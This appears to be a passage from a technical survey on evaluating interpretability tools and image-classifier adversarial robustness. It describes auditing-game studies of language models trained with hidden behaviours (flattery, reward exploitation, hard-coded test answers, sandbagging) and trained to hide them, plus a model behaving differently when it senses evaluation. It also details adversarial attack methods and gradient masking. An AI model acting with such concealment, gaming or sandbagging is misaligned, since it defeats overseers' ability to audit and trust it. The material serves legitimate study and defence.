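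Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components work against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out might score 3.8, for a faithfulness of 1.2. That may satisfy someone who wants the parts that help the model answer correctly, but someone who wants to know how the model behaves also needs the parts that were left out. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, both based on the faithfulness of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. The second is the area between that curve and 1, so zero is best, and a faithfulness of 1.2 counts as an error of 0.2. Using many sizes matters because a circuit that contains the whole network is perfectly faithful but explains nothing.

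The type of ablation makes a large difference. Mueller and colleagues used a fast approximation to activation patching to find circuits in GPT-2, an early language model, for a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. The circuits had an error of 0.03 when the method replaced activations with those from a contrasting prompt and 0.29 when it used average activations, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But they evaluated all the circuits with activations from contrasting prompts, which favored the circuits found that way.

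A model with a known circuit helps show how much that advantage matters. Mueller and colleagues trained one for the same task and scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Here average activations did slightly better, with 0.78 compared with 0.73 for contrasting prompts. Patching each connection exactly, instead of approximating, had produced the lowest error on GPT-2 (0.02), but on the known circuit it scored 0.28, worse than the random ranking's 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. This is one small model on one task, but it shows that a method can find circuits that reproduce the behaviour and still rank the real connections poorly.

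Even the right circuit only lists the parts involved, not what they represent. To test a claim about what a part represents, Mueller and colleagues compare the network with a simple model of the proposed reasoning. For example, a language model might add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, but 30 + 47 does not. If a researcher copies the supposed "carry" features from the second sum into a run of the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

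For Llama 3.1, a method that learns the relevant directions from labelled examples averaged 54% across layers and reached 65% at the best layer. Choosing among ordinary neurons averaged 47%, and choosing among sparse autoencoder features averaged 38%. Across the benchmark's tasks, autoencoder features were no better than neurons. The 65% is hard to interpret because Llama may not add by carrying the one, or it may store the carry somewhere the researchers did not look.

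Later entries to a public competition on the benchmark improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, and that nonlinear methods did much better at locating variables. More flexible methods need more careful checking because, as with a large probe, a flexible enough translation of the activations might fit the researcher's hypothesis even if the model works differently.

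### Hidden flaws and auditing games

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether the tool reveals it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Zhang, Hariharan, Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, 2023) proposed this kind of test after noting that interpretability tools had seldom found bugs that nobody already knew about. The researchers planted 12 Trojans in image classifiers. A Trojan is a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, such as a small patch in the picture. The 16 attribution tools they tested often failed to reveal the Trojans, even on pictures that contained the trigger. In practice an auditor would not have those pictures, and attribution methods can only explain the inputs they are given. The paper therefore also tested seven feature synthesis methods, which construct new inputs to show what a network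 responds to.

Auditing games extend the idea to language models and human investigators. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward signal, and asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it. Three succeeded. In a separate game that year, a team could not use black-box access alone to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Both results come from very few teams, and a team cannot replay a game once it knows the answer.

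Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran each investigation 16 times with each tool.

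With an ordinary chat window the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second language model to write many varied prompts:

- continuing raw text outside the chat format (58.0%);
- writing the user's next message instead of the model's own reply (53.2%);
- continuing a reply whose opening words the agent had chosen (51.6%).

Without the second language model, the same three techniques did no better than the chat window. The agent often ignored them or used them badly, so the gains came largely from how the researchers packaged the techniques.

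In one case, a model had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. When the tool had it write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped on this behaviour.

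Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped with a model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation. On that model, the autoencoders showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Two black-box tools reached 15 in 16 on the same model.

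A tool can reveal a useful clue and still have a low success rate because the agent using it doesn't follow the clue up. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A more capable agent or an experienced person might have investigated these features. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it means that the benchmark measures the tool and its user together.

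A high success rate is also limited as evidence. The agent had ten guesses, but a real auditor who reported ten possible faults, nine of them wrong, would create a lot of work for whoever had to check them. Narrow training like this also leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations. A behaviour that emerged gradually over a long period of training might be harder to find by inspecting the model's internals.

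### Comparison with simpler methods

An interpretability tool adds little if it finds a flaw that a few questions would also have revealed. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared interpretability methods with simple alternatives on two tasks, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The first task was detecting whether a text contained a concept, and the second was steering, which here means making the model work the concept into its answers. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets zero on any of them scores zero overall.

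| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
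| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than steering it with an autoencoder feature. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but was worse than the autoencoder at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model well.

The autoencoder did poorly partly because of its feature labels. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatically written feature descriptions, which they acknowledge are often shallow. Using labelled examples to choose the feature instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, though simply counting words did about as well.

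*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts AxBench. It used supervision to select and relabel features, and steering with them came close to the LoRA result, so the features were better for steering than AxBench had suggested. But LoRA was well behind prompting in the original comparison, and supervision gives up the advantage of working without labelled examples.

Prompting also has weaknesses that AxBench doesn't measure. Wu and colleagues mention that users can get around prompts with jailbreaks, but their test used ordinary instructions. A steering method that scored lower but was harder for users to get around could still be useful.

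Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than a probe that uses all of a layer's activations. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

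The ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar requests. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they were given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information that the task needed.

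The autoencoders' one success was showing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before comparing the probes, which may have improved the linear probes' results as well. They think they could plausibly have found the problem without an autoencoder, given more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods found similar faults in datasets, and that adding autoencoder probes to a set of simpler ones did not consistently improve results.

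This project and similar results elsewhere led to the cutback in sparse autoencoder research that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite. The results don't count against interpretability in general, because a linear probe also uses a model's activations. AxBench is less favourable to the field, since prompting needs no access to the model's internals.

### Searching for something unknown

Detection and steering both start from a concept that somebody has already named. *Position* (2025), which defends sparse autoencoders, argues that their real strength is finding concepts nobody has thought of, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's answers or an overlooked factor that predicts a patient's health. On this view, the negative results arise because detection and steering are the wrong kind of test for sparse autoencoders.

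The distinction is fair, but sparse autoencoders should still be compared with simpler tools. In AuditBench, where the investigator did not know what it was looking for, sparse autoencoders helped with a few behaviours but gave little benefit overall. They might do better with a stronger investigator or a less artificial fault. Researchers could test this by counting how many unexpected and correct findings people make in the same time with and without the tool.

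Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned to pragmatic interpretability in late 2025. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress on a task that can stand in today for a safety problem in advanced AI. It advises researchers to start with prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought, and to design something more complex only when those fail. Smith and colleagues had given the reason earlier, arguing that if a technique is going to be useful for ambitious goals, it should already make something new possible.

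That argument is stronger against a mature technique than a new one. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects in a comment that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory in advance, let alone before the theories existed. This is a good reason to keep funding some research without an immediate use, but it doesn't help us tell future breakthroughs from dead ends, and most explanations that nobody can use don't turn into breakthroughs.

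*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the same proposal, supports the new policy but points out that a stand-in task can stop reflecting the real goal without anyone noticing. For example, a team that practises on models trained to lie could keep improving its score after those models no longer resemble real cases of deception.

### Interpretability in a developer's own tests

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards, and some of that evidence now comes from studying the model's internals. One example is the Anthropic study that Nanda singled out. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8% after researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated.

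The simplest interpretation is that the test itself partly caused the 0%. But changing activations can also cause bad behaviour that the model would not otherwise show. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. To support the first interpretation, researchers would have to show that subtracting unrelated directions of the same size raises the score less.

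Outsiders can't repeat this experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. They can observe how the model answers test questions, which checks the 0% but not the 8%. They could also apply the method to an open-weight model, but that would test the method, not the claim about Claude. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models and the investigator, so anyone with enough computing power can check their results.

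A reader who has to judge an explanation, whether from a paper or from a developer, can ask:

- What score does the same method get on a network with random weights, or with randomly chosen features or connections?
- Is the improvement larger than the difference between two runs with different random seeds?
- What did the researchers put in place of the parts they ablated, and does the result hold with another replacement?
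- Did the explanation predict the effect of a change that the researchers had not used to find it?
- How well does prompting or a linear probe do the same job with the same labelled examples?
- Has the method found a fault that its users did not already know about?
- Can anyone outside the team get the model and repeat the test?

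## Constructing adversarial inputs and measuring robustness

Researchers measure how often a classifier fails on inputs like the "gibbon" picture by attacking every picture in a test set and counting how many the classifier still labels correctly. This procedure is now standard for image classifiers, but many published scores have turned out to be far too high because the researchers used weak attacks.

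### From a threat model to a score

The measurement has four steps:

1. Fix the threat model. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual one gives the attacker white-box access and a budget of 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. Each number in the picture may then move by up to eight brightness steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255.
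2. Write the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the allowed picture with the highest loss.
3. Search for that picture with several different attacks, since no method is sure to find it in a deep network.
4. Report the robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly both before and after every attack.

For a picture x with the correct label y, the problem in the second step is

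max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ,

where f is the classifier, L is the loss and d is the count of numbers in the picture. The last condition keeps every brightness value between black and white.

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 pictures and labels pictures 1 to 900 correctly. One attack makes it mislabel pictures 1 to 300, and another makes it mislabel pictures 101 to 400. Each attack alone leaves 600 correct answers, but only 500 pictures are labeled correctly under both, so the robust accuracy is 50%. Taking the lower of the two separate scores would have given 60%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends combining attacks picture by picture for this reason.

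In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat a result like this 50% as an upper limit on the true figure, whereas a proof gives a lower limit.

Athalye and colleagues also reject threat models that artificially limit the attacker's computing power. A network that an attack breaks in ten seconds is no more robust than one it breaks in one second.

### A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs

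For a linear classifier, the worst possible change is easy to calculate. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and chooses a class by the sign of the total. For example, a classifier might have 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. Its total for one picture is 0.6, and an attacker may change each input by 0.01.

To lower the score, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but all of them push the same way:

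0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1.0

The score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the classifier changes its answer. Any budget above 0.006 would have been enough.

If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each change at random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. The typical total shift is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. Random noise would have to shift the score by 19 times that amount to change the answer, which practically never happens. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, provided the average weight does not shrink, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. With ten inputs, the worst-case shift would be 0.01.

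*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a formula for the change that exactly reverses a linear score:

x′ = x − 2|wᵀx| sign(wᵀx) sign(w) / ‖w‖₁

Here w is the list of weights, wᵀx is the score, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 100 in the example. Applying the formula changes each input by 0.012, which lowers the score from 0.6 to −0.6.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the worst-case change on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. When each pixel could change by 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of that size is large, though people can still read the digits.

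The example explains how tiny changes can add up to a large one, and why adding random noise is a poor test of robustness. It also shows that even a simple model can have this weakness. But a deep network has no fixed list of weights from input to output. Its gradient plays that role and changes with the picture, so the best direction at the original photograph may be a bad one a few brightness steps away. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that a deep network can represent a function that keeps its output constant around each training picture and still gives different pictures different labels, which a linear model cannot do. The linear argument therefore doesn't show that deep networks must be vulnerable, or explain why ordinary training produces ones that are.

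### One step, many steps and the smallest change

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with which Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda example, treats a deep network as if it were linear near the picture:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, a deep network mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting pictures. FGSM is exact for the linear model above, but its main advantage for deep networks is speed.

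Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y)))

The step size is α, and Proj moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, with a budget of 0.031 and steps of 0.010. Four upward steps would take it to 0.540, so Proj moves it back to 0.531. If the gradient changes sign after two steps, PGD can reverse direction at 0.520, while FGSM would have gone straight to 0.531. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used PGD to train networks as well as to attack them.

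A large number of steps does not guarantee a strong attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes, and in most runs the loss stopped rising after the first few steps. When a paper reports "PGD with 1,000 steps", most of those steps may have added little to the attack.

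Carlini and Wagner's attacks look for the smallest change that succeeds instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the problem as

maximise L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖,

where a larger λ puts more weight on keeping the change small. The attacker repeats the search with different values of λ and keeps the smallest successful change. A common choice for L is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the right class. If "panda" has a logit of 5 and "gibbon" has 3, L is −2, and the network's answer is wrong as soon as L is above zero. This method gives a distance for every picture, so researchers can work out the robust accuracy at any budget from one set of results. Carlini and Wagner found pictures that Inception v3 mislabelled after they had changed only the last binary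 digit of each pixel value.

Researchers now commonly report results for several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results at 8/255 for FGSM, PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, a Carlini–Wagner attack, and the worst case across these attacks for each image. All four attacks use the network's gradient, so a defence that hides the gradient could defeat them all. The paper therefore also reports results for AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one that doesn't need the gradient.

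### Attacks without the weights

The black-box method in AutoAttack is the Square Attack, which needs only the model's class scores. It makes random changes to an image and keeps those that move the scores toward a misclassification. Croce and Hein allow it 5,000 queries per image.

Attackers can also work without the target's scores, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. The attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with white-box methods and submits the results to the target. Goodfellow notes that an attacker who trains the substitute on separate data relies partly on luck. Training the substitute to imitate the target's answers makes transfer more likely but requires querying the target.

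Attacking several substitute models at once also improves transfer. Goodfellow reproduces results from 2016 in which researchers made pictures to fool four image classifiers and then tested them on a fifth. Whichever classifier was held out labelled at most 6% of the pictures correctly. The changes were large, typically about 17 brightness steps, so the experiment does not show that transfer is this reliable at 4/255 or 8/255.

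Adversarial examples transfer even between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and support vector machines, partly because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar things. Transfer attacks need no gradient from the defended network, so they provide a check on white-box measurements of robustness.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

A network may resist gradient attacks without being robust. Suppose it gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 1, which softmax converts into 87% confidence in the first class. Multiplying every logit by 100 wouldn't change the predicted class for any input, but it would bring the first class's probability so close to 100% that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the others to zero. The gradient of the loss would then be exactly zero too. PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the gradient's sign, so it would still work with a tiny gradient, but a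 zero gradient leaves the input unchanged. PGD would therefore fail to find adversarial examples even though the network has the same ones as before.

Defensive distillation trains a second network to reproduce the softened confidence scores of a first. It appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced the effect to large logits. They scaled the logits down during the attack, made two other small changes and succeeded on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. Their later attacks succeeded on 100%, and examples made on an undefended network also worked against the distilled one.

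This failure is generally called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference for 2018, all of which were claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the defenders' own threat models. The two defences that were not broken were both forms of adversarial training.

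One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of digits. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, and a digit flips only at 0.70. Because a small change in brightness usually leaves the code unchanged, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but replaced the encoding's step function with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, reduced the accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept almost 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust, because the network had trained against a weak attack and hadn't learned to resist a stronger one.

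Another defence randomly resized each picture and padded its edges before classifying it. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random choice learns little about the next. The defence's designers considered attacks over many random choices "computationally impossible", and the strongest attack they tried left an accuracy of 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by averaging the gradient over a sample of random choices, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

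### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

The smooth ramp and the averaged gradient are adaptive attacks, which attackers design after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this had solved the problem by attacking 13 recent defences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, most of them to the level of an undefended or baseline model. The designers of 12 defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

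The new attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known techniques. The original evaluations had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Several had also used a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. For example, an attacker might try to make the logit for "panda" as low as possible. If all the other logits fall with it, "panda" can still have the highest logit, so the attack can fail even if the search finds the lowest possible value.

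Some of the 13 defences tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker can often get past a detector by altering the input until its activations at an inner layer match those of an ordinary picture from another class.

AutoAttack takes a different approach and standardises the attack. Croce and Hein combined four methods and fixed all their settings in advance, so a defender cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly. Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with large steps and halve them whenever fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss so far has stopped improving. One uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss and the other a ratio of logits:

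−(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the ratio is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so large logits can't hide the gradient as described above. The third method, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth is the Square Attack.

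Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involved no randomness. For 48 of them, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original researchers had restarted PGD 180 times.

The results for four CIFAR-10 models show why the set needs different kinds of attack. The figures are percentage accuracies at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

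| Model | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | Worst case over all four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Model with vanishing gradients (2019) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
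| Model with the widest disagreement (2020) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

For the adversarially trained model, the three gradient attacks give results within half a percentage point of each other. The last model's accuracy is 89.48% under PGD with the usual loss, but zero when the loss is changed. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so a slight change to the image can alter which activations are kept and change the output abruptly. Its designers intended this to hinder gradient attacks. FAB fails completely against this defence, while random search does better than any method that uses the gradient.

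AutoAttack takes little effort to run and is hard to misuse, but it can't adapt to a new defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied, and that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test. A poor result is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but after a good result someone still needs to study the particular defence and try to break it.

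### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a gradient attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although extra knowledge should never hurt.
- Robust accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited budget. The attacker could then replace the picture with any other, so every attack should succeed.
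- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful, although it allows every change that the smaller one did.

The results originally reported for thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. Accuracy was 80% under white-box attacks but only 67% on examples transferred from another network. An early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues showed the same sign faintly. Their adversarially trained network had an error rate of 17.9% when attacked directly with FGSM and 19.6% on examples made for an undefended network.

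These checks need only a few extra runs, and software can do some of them. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automatic check that flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 64%. A defence can mask its gradients without producing any of the five signs, so passing the checks does not guarantee that a score is correct.

### The most robust classifiers in 2026

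RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 models in July 2026 with ordinary classifiers, which their developers had not trained to resist attacks. The leaders were:

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary classifier, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
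| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. All four leading models are adversarially trained networks that researchers then modified to suppress small variations in the activations. They date from 2024, and the leaderboard has no models from later years, so better models may exist that nobody has submitted.

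Robustness has improved slowly. The 2018 model in the earlier table scored 44.04% on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.28% for the leader under the same attack and budget. An attacker can still make the leader mislabel about a quarter of the test pictures with changes that people barely notice. On ImageNet, the one ℓ∞ model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 scored 27.6%.

Whether the loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of clean pictures right and no attacked ones, and a share p of all pictures are attacks. The most robust model does better overall when

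93.6(1 − p) + 75.28p > 99.5(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 7%. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 16%. Goodfellow made a comparison of this kind in 2018 and found that one ImageNet defence was worth using if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, which is wrong for a security system in which one successful attack matters more than many ordinary errors. It also takes the robust accuracy at face value, and a stronger attack would raise the threshold.

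Comparing a defended model with the best ordinary classifier also mixes the accuracy lost to the defence with the effect of differences in network design. Bunzel compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of clean accuracy of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is less certain because more than half of its matches were only approximate.

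### Beyond the stated budget

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the perturbation budget and norm tested. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, for one network design and training method, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The 8/255 budget has no special significance outside the benchmark, and an attacker who accepts a slightly grainy image can exceed it.

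Changing the norm changes which pictures the attacker may submit. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. An ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 allows the attacker to change one of them by 0.5, about 16 times as much as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. But changing all 3,072 by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives an ℓ₂ distance of about 1.74, well over the ℓ₂ limit of 0.5. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a network can be robust within one and vulnerable within the other. The 87.28% and 75.28% in the table are therefore scores on different tests and do not show which model is more robust.

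*Auto-ART* tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking. When an image counted as safe only if it survived attacks under several norms, the models scored an average of 23.5 percentage points lower than under the single norm. Their robustness was at least partly specific to the type of change that the leaderboard measures.

Unforeseen-attack tests are designed to measure this weakness. The developer trains the network against some kinds of change, such as ℓ∞ perturbations, and the evaluator attacks it with others, such as rotations, colour shifts or patterns that resemble fog. The evaluator still searches for the rotation or fog pattern that most increases the network's error on each picture, so the test is harder than one that uses ordinary blur or camera noise, which isn't optimised against the network. The multi-norm result comes from a mild version of this test, since an ℓ₂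 perturbation is still a small change to pixel values.

The result of a robustness test can depend on who moves first. Goodfellow observes that a defender who sees the attack first can train on it and will usually win, but that is little evidence of how the defense will handle the next attack. Ordinary white-box tests address this by letting the attacker move second, though researchers still announce the budget and norm beforehand. An unforeseen-attack test also keeps the kind of change to the input secret. It works properly only once, because developers can train on the new attacks after they are published. A good score also covers only the kinds of change the evaluator thought of.

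*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews a decade of defences and concludes that adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks within the threat model it was trained for, but does not protect against attacks under other threat models. None of the threat models on the leaderboard covers the attack Gilmer and colleagues described, in which an illegal streamer crops a boxing match to get past a copyright filter.

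## Training for robustness and proving it

Adversarial training alters pictures to fool a network as it learns, then trains the network on them. This greatly raises accuracy under attack but does not prove that the network is robust, since a stronger attack may still succeed. Other methods do give proofs, but usually for less accurate classifiers.

### A minimum over a maximum

A team at MIT wrote robust training as a single problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

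min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on a picture. E averages this worst-case loss over labelled pictures, and the outer minimum is over the weights θ, which are chosen to keep that average low.

The linear classifier with 1,000 inputs illustrates how this changes what a network learns. The absolute values of its weights added up to 100, so an attacker with a budget of 0.01 could lower its score by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4. Suppose other weights, with absolute values adding up to 20, give the same picture a score of 0.5. The attacker can lower that score by only 0.2, to 0.3. Ordinary training favors the first set of weights because it scores higher on the clean picture, while adversarial training favors the second because it scores higher under attack.

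Training a deep network repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each picture with a few steps of PGD, from a random start within the budget.
3. Hold the altered pictures fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Step 3 treats the altered pictures as constants, although the attacker would choose different ones if the weights changed. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the MIT team relied on experiments. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This suggests that PGD seldom misses a picture with a much higher loss, but it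 does not prove that no such picture exists.

### Choices and costs

The developer has to choose a budget, an attack and a mix of clean and attacked pictures. The budget matters because robustness may not extend beyond it. The MIT team trained a network on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when attacks went slightly over that limit.

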